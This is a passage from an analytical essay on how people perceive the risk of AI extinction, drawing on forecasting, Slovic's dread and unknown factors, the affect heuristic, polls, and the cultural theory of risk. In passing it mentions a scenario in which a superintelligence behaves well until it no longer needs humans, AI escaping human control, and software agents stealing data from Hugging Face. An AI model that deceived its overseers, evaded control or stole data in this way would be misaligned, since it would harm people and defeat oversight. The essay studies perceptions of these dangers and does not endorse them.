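Neither man's record shows how well he can forecast extinction. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and finding out which ones were wrong, and nobody can do this with extinction. In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted on AI as Normal Technology their essay against such probabilities. They object that estimates of existential risk, unlike most other numerical forecasts, don't come from a validated method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

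One response is to forecast smaller disasters as well. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a system in which several leading AI models do this automatically, described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Harford explains that the models estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. The smaller losses are observable and may help us understand the larger ones. So far the models put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

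People disagree about how much small disasters tell us about large ones. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligent system behaves well and cures most diseases until it no longer needs people. Someone who finds this plausible will take little comfort from several quiet years. But someone who expects society to learn from accidents may see a series of moderate AI disasters as the usual way technologies become safer. Both would need to say in advance which pattern of small disasters would count against their view.

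The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made superintelligence a serious academic topic, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Because the experts thought it nine times as likely, a yes would favor them more strongly than any of the four AI outcomes scored so far. But it would be evidence about the arrival of AGI, which the two groups in the 2023 project hardly disagreed about.

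## Measuring how the danger feels

Alexander and Pinker disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, but their estimates don't measure how much either man dreads it. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% may feel very differently about it, and their feelings may have influenced their estimates. In the 1970s, psychologists developed a way to measure such feelings about nuclear power and other hazards.

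### From thirty hazards to two factors

The engineer Chauncey Starr had already tried to infer people's attitudes from accident statistics. He argued in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as drivers do, than when someone else imposes them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Their participants, 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, judged 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery and swimming. Some judged how risky each one was, and others how beneficial. They also used seven-point scales to rate each one on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether science understands it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people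 can think about it calmly.

This produces a grid of average ratings with 30 rows and nine columns. Some columns nearly repeat others, because hazards that people call new are usually also ones they call poorly understood. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that could reproduce most of the grid. With two factors, it approximates the rating of hazard h on quality q (measured from the average for that quality) as

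rating(h, q) ≈ a(q) × F₁(h) + b(q) × F₂(h)

F₁ and F₂ are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a and b measure how closely the quality follows each factor. The method finds the values that leave the least variation unexplained. Researchers then name each factor after the qualities that follow it most closely, so the names are their interpretation.

Two factors were enough to reproduce most of the 1978 ratings. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) contains the best-known version of the result, a map of 81 hazards based on 18 qualities. One axis is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfair and involuntary. The other is the unknown factor, which is high for hazards that seem new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more than the unknown factor, and the more of it a hazard aroused, the riskier people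 judged the hazard and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

Slovic also reported how 15 professional risk assessors ranked the 30 original hazards, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 4 |
| Surgery | 10 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The public's did not, but ignorance doesn't fully explain the difference, because laypeople asked to estimate annual deaths did fairly well. The two groups meant different things by "risk". Laypeople knew that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year but still ranked it the riskiest, partly because they were thinking about a disastrous year.

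Researchers can compare how experts and the public rate their feelings about AI catastrophe, but they cannot tell from the ratings which group's level of fear fits the danger, because human extinction has no annual death count to check the ratings against.

### AI catastrophe on the map

The table below places AI catastrophe, as the concerned group describes it, on Slovic's two factors, using the qualities that make up each factor. These placements are judgements, not survey results.

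| Factor | Quality | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Uncontrollable | Yes, since people would have lost control of the system |
| | Catastrophic | As much as anything can be |
| | Involuntary | Yes, because most people have no say in whether companies build it |
| | Unfair | Yes, because a few companies take the profits and everybody bears the risk |
| | Dangerous to future generations | Yes, because there might be none |
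| | Hard to think about calmly | Unclear, since many people use AI every day and like it |
| Unknown | New | Yes |
| | Unobservable | Mostly, because nobody can look at a system and read off its goals |
| | Poorly understood by science | Yes, since informed estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred |
| | Delayed | Partly, since years of harmless use might come before a sudden disaster |

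This puts AI catastrophe in the most feared corner of the map, near nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) likewise describes AI in general as typically new and hard to control.

Many sceptics would reject the first row. LeCun thinks engineers can control what AI systems do, and a large part of the dispute is over whether he is right. The word "uncontrollable" describes a feeling of helplessness, but it also states a belief about machines. If a survey found that people who call AI uncontrollable also find it frightening, the result would therefore fit an ordinary disagreement about engineering as well as it fit the perceived-risk explanation.

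The theory predicts that people who accept the concerned group's description will be extremely afraid. The public is worried, but less than the map suggests. In an older poll, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In the forecasting survey for 2025, fewer than one American in a hundred named technology as the country's biggest problem.

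One explanation is that AI catastrophe lacks vivid images and past experience, which also raise perceived risk. People tend to judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compare AI with nuclear war. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, moved an audience that had seen pictures of Hiroshima and included many people who remembered the Second World War. For AI takeover, people have *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, which may make the danger easier to picture and harder to take seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people ever searched the internet for "AI extinction", while searches about regulating AI rose after news reports of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

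Real accidents could supply the missing images. Slovic argued that an accident with few victims can cause great alarm if it happens in an unfamiliar system, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody but led to much stricter regulation. The attack on Hugging Face might have a similar effect, though a theft of data by software agents is harder to picture than a damaged reactor.

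A more basic limitation is that the map compares hazards, while the dispute over AI is between people judging the same hazard. Average ratings can explain why people fear nuclear power more than swimming, but not why one informed person fears AI more than another. To study differences between people, Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. They put 29% in the most alarmed group, which they called Extreme Alarm. Groups that were more concerned about AI also considered dangers on the road, such as speeding and drunk driving, more serious. Similarly, tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern in their survey to cultural worldviews, but it could also come from an anxious temperament or a habit of choosing the strongest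 answer on questionnaires.

### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

Risk and benefit usually go together, since people seldom tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to judge riskier things as less beneficial. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power will call it useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it will say the opposite.

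To test this, they gave people short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Some passages described only the benefits, as either high or low, and others described only the risks. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risk as lower, though the passage hadn't mentioned risk. Information about risk changed judgements of benefit in the same way. When participants in another experiment had to answer quickly, their judgements of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed. This supports the idea that the feeling is a shortcut, because people rely more on shortcuts when they have no time to think.

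In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) looked for the same opposition in views of AI. They recruited 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person read 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71 about what AI might do within ten years, and rated each for likelihood, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

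| Average over all statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |

Among the public, people who saw more risk saw much less benefit. The correlation was −0.64, so one rating accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other, compared with only 9% among experts. The public also gave risk more weight than experts did when judging whether a development was good or bad overall. Perceived benefit influenced the public's judgment about twice as much as perceived risk did, and the experts' about three times as much.

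These correlations probably overstate how closely people's feelings about risk and benefit are linked. Someone who happened to draw statements about loneliness and surveillance would report more risk and less benefit than someone who drew statements about medicine, even if both felt the same about AI. But experts and the public drew from the same list, so this cannot easily explain why the correlation was so much stronger among the public. Experts may know enough about particular uses of AI not to rely on a general feeling about it.

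Brauner and colleagues' results confirm that feelings and judgements of risk are correlated, but not which came first. Both could also follow from a third belief. For example, someone who expects AI systems to reliably do what people ask has good reason to call them both useful and safe. Finucane's experiments show that information about benefits can change judgements of risk without any evidence about risk, but this doesn't establish that a particular accelerationist reached his estimate that way.

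Many of the concerned people at the centre of the AI debate also don't fit the pattern, though accelerationists such as Andreessen do. The story in *AI 2027* includes enormous benefits as well as extinction, and Hubinger helps to build the technology he fears. These people think great power makes AI both more useful and more dangerous. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported mixed feelings among the general public too, with Americans optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about their jobs.

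### Experts who are not all calm

Brauner and colleagues' averages look like the old finding about nuclear power, with calm experts and a frightened public. Their results for single statements are more complicated:

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 | −81 | −43 |
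| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 | −51 | −46 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 | −67 | −51 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 | 50 | 4 |

The groups differed enormously over whether AI would destroy humanity within ten years, but much less over how risky that outcome was. Both rated it a smaller risk to themselves than AI supervising their private lives. People may discount unlikely outcomes or react to whatever feels close to them, since this ranking makes little sense if "risk" means how bad the outcome would be. A risk rating can mix severity, probability and feeling in unknown proportions.

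The public's ratings of value are even stranger. The destruction of humanity averaged −43 on a scale whose six answers correspond to −100, −60, −20, 20, 60 and 100, so many people did not choose the most negative answer. Careless answers are a likelier reason than a few Germans welcoming the end of humanity. The text of the study describes the public as more negative than the experts about this outcome, but the experts' average was more negative. Only about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each statement, which makes the experts' figures especially rough.

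The experts were also loosely selected. Brauner and colleagues found them through academic contacts and by emailing recent paper authors and conference presenters, and 77 of the 119 came from Germany. Eleven described their knowledge of AI as basic. The group may be calmer than the conference authors in the AI Impacts survey, but the two studies asked different questions over different periods.

In other comparisons, laypeople are not consistently more worried than insiders. In 2025, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts and the public the same questions. The public was more pessimistic about AI's effects on people's curiosity, creativity and ability to make decisions. A YouGov survey about technology in general found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 43% of those who had worked in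 the technology industry.

Nearly all the experts on nuclear power were calm about it, so the public's fear seemed to need explaining. With AI, some of the most frightened people are those who build it, so expertise does little to predict how afraid someone will be.

### Calling extinction likely and carrying on

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 American adults online. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. These figures are far above those of most experts. Yet 58% of the sample had used a chatbot. Of those users, 85% found chatbots helpful and only 15% described their experience as mostly negative.

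The essay contrasts these answers with what people do. The largest protest specifically about AI safety by then, held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. One might think that far more people would have protested by now if most really expected AI to destroy humanity.

George Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people judge how likely and how bad a danger is, and also react to it emotionally. When the judgement and the emotion conflict, the emotion often determines what people do. Someone who knows that flying is safe may still refuse to board a plane. The emotion responds strongly to vivid images, personal experience and closeness in time, but only weakly to probability. In experiments where people waited for an electric shock, their bodies reacted to how strong they expected it to be, and hardly at all to how likely it was.

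On this theory, a person can sincerely call extinction likely and do nothing because the thought produces no fear. AI catastrophe would be the reverse of the fear of flying, since people would rate the risk as high but feel little fear. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a hint of such distance in a survey of 2,519 Americans that same October, in which 49% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society but only 35% said the same for the average American.

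But there are simpler explanations. One more marcher in London would hardly have changed the chance of extinction, so someone could be truly afraid and still stay at home. The poll question, as reported, also gave no date, and people may do little about something they expect in 300 years.

Many answers may also not have been firm beliefs. Android Central reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would go on improving but never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must have said this and also expected AI to become too advanced to control. The two answers are compatible, since people can lose control of things less intelligent than themselves, but few respondents can have worked out a position that combines them. Someone who picks "somewhat likely" in a few seconds has not made the same kind of estimate as a forecaster who spent 80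 hours on the question.

Polls from September 2026 show that people do want something done. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Politico in which 17% of 2,064 American adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same survey, 48% wanted development paused. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Respondents can agree with a policy without having to do anything about it, so these results are consistent with the idea that their belief has little emotional force. They are also consistent with the ordinary view that governments, not private citizens, should deal with such dangers.

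The 2025 poll and Politico's poll asked different questions, so they don't support SmarterArticles' conclusion that the insiders' warnings of early September made more people believe in extinction. The 2025 poll asked how likely destruction was, while Politico's asked how large the risk was and let people choose "moderate". Quinnipiac's polling is more informative because it repeated a question. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). That rise came before the September warnings, and the share was 53% after them.

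Risk as feelings can also explain why either side might be wrong. The concerned may have thought about extinction so often and in such detail that it has become vivid and therefore seems likely. The sceptics may be calm because nothing in their experience resembles it. We can't tell whether either side's feeling is too strong or too weak without already knowing how large the danger is.

### What moves people

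If vividness and closeness matter as much as Loewenstein and colleagues think, warnings about jobs or children should move people more than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and, from each set, picked the messages most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition.

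Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six, so the summary's claim that it came last in every group is too strong.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid extinction messages partly because they avoid thinking about death. Their results make this doubtful, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, yet did moderately well. Experience seems a better explanation, because people know what bombs do.

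The test used only three messages per theme, so one badly chosen sentence can ruin a theme's result, as happened with mental health. Respondents also had to rank the messages, and one that ranks last might still persuade people who see it alone. No one checked whether respondents later signed anything. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, which makes the result more credible, but they had also argued beforehand for talking about jobs and children.

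A message can change what people worry about even if it doesn't make them act. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the AI ethics camp's complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed different groups news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then asked how worried people were about each kind of danger. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which remained their larger concern.

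This is better evidence about causes than any of the polls, because people were randomly assigned the headlines they read. Some of the public's concern about extinction can evidently come from what people happen to read. But the experiments measured worry shortly after people read a few headlines, and the ethics camp's complaint is also about legislators' limited time and research funders' limited money. Devoting more of either to one danger could still leave less for another, even if ordinary readers can worry about both.

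## Measuring cultural values: the cultural theory of risk

Slovic's map can't explain why one American fears nuclear power and her neighbour doesn't. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and Wildavsky proposed that which dangers people fear depends on the kind of society they want to live in.

### Choosing what to fear

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can attend to every danger, because some are unknown and no one person can know all the others. People still have to decide what to guard against and what to ignore, and they don't seem to decide by the size of the danger alone. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, retells its example of a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry. Hacking adds that when Americans began to protest about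 pollution, around 1965, it was often less bad than it had been before.

Douglas and Wildavsky thought blame guides a group's choice of which dangers to fear. Once a group agrees that an activity is dangerous, it can blame the people who do it and restrict them. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, live on milk. They believe their cows will suffer if anyone who has eaten vegetables drinks milk without first fasting for twelve hours and purging. Farmers live among the Hima and compete with them for land, but under this rule no farmer can safely keep a cow. The belief therefore helps the Hima keep control of the cattle and preserve the way of life that depends on them, whether or not anyone intended it to.

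The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that each belief about danger helps some ways of life and harms others, because it makes certain conduct look harmful. The second is that people tend to adopt the beliefs that help their own way of life. If both are true, a dispute about risk is part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society", as Douglas and Wildavsky put it. The second claim is harder to establish. The Hima rule shows that a belief can benefit a group, but people may hold such a belief for reasons other than its benefit.

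### Grid and group

Douglas compared ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how strongly a person belongs to a bounded community whose decisions bind its members. "Grid" is how much fixed rules and roles, such as those based on age, sex, rank or descent, determine what a person may do. A career soldier is high on both, while a self-employed trader may be low on both.

Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, describe the four positions that these dimensions produce:

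| Position | Group | Grid | Typical fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Strong | High | Threats to social order, such as crime |
| Egalitarian | Strong | Low | Irreversible global damage, and technologies run by powerful or secretive institutions |
| Individualist | Weak | Low | Interference with people's freedom to bargain, such as regulation of business |
| Fatalist | Weak | High | Nothing in particular, because precautions seem futile |

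Nuclear power was the standard example of how people can read the same safety report and still disagree about the risk. A hierarchist trusts the experts who approve a reactor. An individualist likes industry and suspects that talk of danger will lead to more regulation. An egalitarian sees nuclear power as controlled by a remote, unaccountable authority and readily believes that it is unsafe.

### Why protest groups favour enormous dangers

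*Risk and Culture* is mostly about environmental protest in the United States. Douglas and Wildavsky placed government and big companies at the "center" of society and protest groups at its "border". People at the center expect the future to resemble the past, while people at the border expect things to get worse.

Many border groups are what the book calls sects, whether or not they are religious. A sect is a voluntary organisation, so its members can leave. If they also insist on being equal, no leader has much authority to settle their quarrels. A shared enemy helps hold the group together, and that enemy is the outside world, which it sees as greedy, impure and about to bring disaster on everyone. A small or repairable danger would not justify much devotion. In a passage Hacking quotes, Douglas and Wildavsky write that "the idea of global, irreversible damage serves well". A hidden danger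 is also useful, because the group can claim to have noticed what the complacent center missed. When a sect splits, each part can find a new form of pollution to fight.

The best illustration is the split in the Sierra Club, an old conservation society with a hierarchical structure. It grew quickly under an energetic leader, and its traditional members feared that growth would ruin its character. They won a vote, and the leader left to found Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and campaigned against pollution, while the Sierra Club went on organising hikes and protecting wilderness. But the story doesn't show that the form of organisation came before the alarm about pollution, because people who were already alarmed may have wanted a different kind of group. Hacking enjoyed the book's anecdotes but called its theory a "scanty and ill-tested theoretical map".

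Applying this account to people worried about AI is an inference, since the book appeared decades before the present debate. The danger fits very well. Extinction is as large and irreversible as a danger can be, and those who are worried say that nobody can tell an AI system's goals by looking at it. Jacob Coxon's accusation that AI companies are gambling with people's lives also sounds like a warning from the border. However, anyone who studies existential catastrophe will describe irreversible damage, whatever kind of group they belong to, so part of the fit comes from how existential catastrophe is defined.

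The organisations fit less well. Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic are at the center by any ordinary standard. The concerned also have famous leaders, while the leaders of the sects in the book must stay almost invisible. According to Kirkus Reviews, Douglas and Wildavsky attributed the growth of environmental groups after the Second World War partly to more affluent citizens with college degrees. Many of the concerned are highly educated, but so are their opponents.

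The AI ethics camp is a bigger problem for the theory. Its concern for exploited workers and victims of discrimination makes it look like the most egalitarian camp in the debate. We would expect it to welcome the idea that rich companies are about to cause a global catastrophe, but some of its members call that idea a distraction. The theory may work better for small protest groups, such as the few hundred people who marched in London, though we would need to know how those groups make decisions.

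Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which is close to what people at the center believe, according to cultural theory. On this theory, such an assumption could come from a person's position in society. But most of these sceptics were superforecasters, who also had a practical reason for the assumption, because forecasts of little change are often accurate.

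### From anthropology to a questionnaire

Anecdotes about organisations can't show how many people think as the theory predicts. Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, made the first attempt to measure this and published his main results in 1990 and 1991. He used two surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents. The surveys weren't designed to test the theory, but they included many questions about political attitudes, which Dake combined into separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. He added fatalism later.

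Kahan sees two faults in Dake's scales. Answers to questions on the same scale were often only weakly correlated, which suggests the questions weren't measuring a single thing. Also, because hierarchy and egalitarianism had separate scales, one person could score high on both, and the theory doesn't clearly predict what such a person will fear.

Kahan and his collaborators used two scales instead. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and corresponds to grid. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and corresponds to group. Each person's answers place them at a single point on the map.

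| Scale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Dake: hierarchy | "I'm for my country, right or wrong." |
| Dake: egalitarianism | "Racial injustice is a very serious problem in society today." |
| Dake: individualism | "In this country, the most able rise to the top." |
| Dake: fatalism | "Cooperating with others rarely works." |
| Kahan: hierarchical end | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
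| Kahan: egalitarian end | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Kahan: individualist end | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Kahan: communitarian end | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

Psychologists usually use Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently people answer a scale's questions. It is 1 when the answers agree perfectly, and a common minimum is 0.7. Kahan reports that both of his scales regularly exceed 0.7 in American samples.

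Kahan's scales also change the theory. In the original theory, a person with a weak group and a high grid is a fatalist, but Kahan expects someone more like a cowboy, who resents the government and runs his own ranch with strict roles for wives, children and hired hands. This man would dismiss warnings about climate change but worry a good deal about moral decline. Kahan suspects that fatalism is a personality trait rather than a way of life.

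Douglas remarked that Kahan's questions had an American feel. Kahan agrees that they would probably work badly elsewhere, and thinks researchers should write new ones for each country, since a Swede might not understand a complaint about welfare cheats as an American does. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because if values fail to predict fears in Sweden, a supporter can say the questions were wrong.

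### How values could change beliefs

Douglas and Wildavsky explained beliefs about danger by how those beliefs help sustain a way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation because a way of life cannot itself make people hold the beliefs that sustain it. Kahan looks for the cause in individual psychology. People get friendship, status and self-respect from the groups they belong to, and someone who disagrees with her group about an important fact may lose some of these. She therefore has a motive, usually unconscious, to believe what the group believes. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, the central idea of his theory of cultural cognition.

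He thinks the best evidence for it comes from a survey of 1,800 Americans. White men tend to rate all sorts of risks lower than women and minorities do. For environmental risks, Kahan and his collaborators found that the extreme scepticism of white men with hierarchical values accounted for the whole difference. Kahan's explanation is that these men gain status from positions of authority in industry and government, and people who warn about pollution blame industry and government. The survey fits this explanation, but it didn't measure what anybody stood to lose by changing their mind.

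The motive can affect beliefs in several ways. People look for information that suits their group and judge it more favorably. They also draw different lessons from the same memorable event. After a school shooting, some Americans become more worried about guns, and others about laws that stop citizens from carrying guns to defend themselves. The availability heuristic alone would predict that everyone becomes more afraid of the same thing.

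Values also affect whom people regard as an expert. In one experiment, participants read about a professor with a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some read that he considered deep burial of nuclear waste safe, and others that he considered it dangerous. Participants were much more likely to call him a trustworthy expert when he reached the conclusion that people with their values usually prefer.

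Another experiment tested whether an expert's values affect how people respond to the expert's arguments. About 1,500 Americans gave their views on a vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some first read arguments for and against the vaccine. Others read the same arguments with photographs of fictional experts, whose book titles (such as *The War on American Manhood*) indicated their values. People disagreed most when each argument came from the kind of expert they would expect to make it. They disagreed less when an expert who shared their values argued for the side they would normally reject, or when the experts' values did not correspond to the two sides. Kahan concludes that people trust those who seem to share their values. This can be reasonable, since few people can assess a vaccine themselves and most have to trust someone else.

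### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

On most controversial risks, people have already heard what their side thinks. To avoid this, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, asked about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules. In December 2006, more than 80% of their American sample had heard little or nothing about it. The few who knew about it mostly liked it, so some observers expected the public to approve as people learned more. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls this the familiarity hypothesis.

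About 1,500 people read only a short definition. About 350 others also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as particles that are harmful to breathe in and invisible spying devices. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, where 4 meant the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

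| Average rating | Definition only | With the two paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Whole sample | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information had almost no effect on the overall average, but it moved these two groups in opposite directions. Before reading it, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points. The people who read the paragraphs were chosen at random, so we can be fairly confident that the paragraphs caused the change.

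The change was also small, with each group moving 0.16 points on a scale that spans three points. Kahan's later account of the same experiment makes the change look larger. In that account, 61% of each group see more benefit than risk without the information, compared with 86% of one group and 23% of the other with it. These percentages come from simulations with a statistical model, not from counting answers. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and make it easier to call a small change significant.

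The experiment doesn't show that values alone made participants' views diverge, because the researchers couldn't assign people's values at random. Liberals and conservatives also diverged, as did black and white participants. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Someone with good reason to think that companies conceal the harm they do should be more worried by a warning about dangerous particles than someone who trusts companies.

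The study also helps explain how knowledge and concern are related. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those who already knew about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But those who knew about it were also less worried about guns, the internet and mad cow disease, and learning about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about mad cow disease. Something else must have made them both more interested in the technology and less worried about danger. Kahan and colleagues found that individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, especially if they were also hierarchical. The link between familiarity and concern in Field's survey of AI researchers could have a similar explanation.

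### How much values explain

In surveys of many risks at once, values predict people's fears only weakly. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) gave Dake's questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. They rated 51 risks, many of them technological or environmental, and 36 broader concerns about society. On average, Dake's three scales explained 3.4% of the variance in the risk ratings and 9.3% in the ratings of concerns.

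Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that people rate the danger of AI from 0 to 100, and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance is 20² = 400. Suppose also that the ratings have a correlation of 0.25 with egalitarianism. If we predict each person's rating from her egalitarianism alone, somebody one standard deviation more egalitarian than average should be 0.25 × 20 = 5 points above the average rating. Our predictions then have a standard deviation of 5 and a variance of 25:

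25 / 400 = 0.0625

Egalitarianism thus explains about 6% of the variance, which is the correlation squared, and leaves a variance of 375. Knowing a stranger's values would therefore hardly help us guess how dangerous she thinks AI is, since the typical error of a prediction falls only from 20 points to about 19.4.

But the same correlation could be visible in public life. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of the more egalitarian half of the population would rate the danger above average, compared with 42% of the less egalitarian half. This difference could decide a vote, and it would be larger among activists, who tend to have stronger values.

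Studies in Europe had similar results. Sjöberg's review of earlier work, most of it European, found that values explained about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. Marris and colleagues surveyed 201 people in Norfolk, England, and found the patterns the theory predicts, but values explained at most 14% of the variance in how people perceived any one risk. The qualities Slovic used, such as dread, explained as much as 50%. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, tried Dake's questionnaire on 1,022 people and found very weak but statistically significant correlations. In a sample of that size, even a correlation of about 0.06 is significant, though it explains less than 0.5% of the variance.

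Defenders of the theory sometimes blame the questionnaires. A scale with a lot of random error will understate the correlation, and alpha for Dake's scales in the Fresno study ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. We can roughly correct for this by dividing the explained variance by the reliability of the scale. With a reliability of 0.7, for example, 5% becomes

0.05 / 0.7 ≈ 0.07

Sjöberg reached the same figure of 7%, and concluded that poor reliability could not rescue the theory.

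A better defence is that the comparison with Slovic's approach is unfair. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) point out in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* that ratings of qualities such as dread refer directly to the risks that people are judging. Someone who says she dreads nuclear power has almost said that she thinks it risky. The view that the government interferes too much doesn't mention nuclear power, so even a modest correlation between that view and perceived nuclear risk tells us something new.

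The average may also hide some strong relationships. A survey of 51 risks includes many that no movement has taken up, and the theory gives no reason to expect values to matter much for these. Sjöberg replies that if researchers look at enough risks, one will show a strong relationship by chance. Both points are reasonable, and researchers can address both by saying beforehand which risks they expect values to matter for. Kahan did this for several American political disputes, including those over guns and abortion, and reports that values predicted people's beliefs better than education, income, personality or political ideology did.

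Sjöberg's detailed results count against the theory more than his averages do. The concerns that Dake's scales explained best were poverty, racial injustice, civil liberties, civil disobedience and concentrated power, not the dangers of technology. Part of this success was guaranteed, because some of the same statements appeared in both the scales and the list of concerns. For example, agreeing that racial injustice is a very serious problem raises a person's egalitarianism score on Dake's scale, and racial injustice is also one of the 36 concerns.

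People's general tendency to worry predicted their risk ratings far better than their values did. When Sjöberg combined each person's average rating of the other risks with measures of general concern, trust and dissatisfaction, he explained 48% of the variance in ratings of a typical risk. Adding Dake's scales raised this by less than one percentage point. Some of that 48% probably reflects the way people fill in questionnaires, since some choose high numbers for everything. But participants in the 2022 tournament also tended to be worried, or calm, about several dangers at once.

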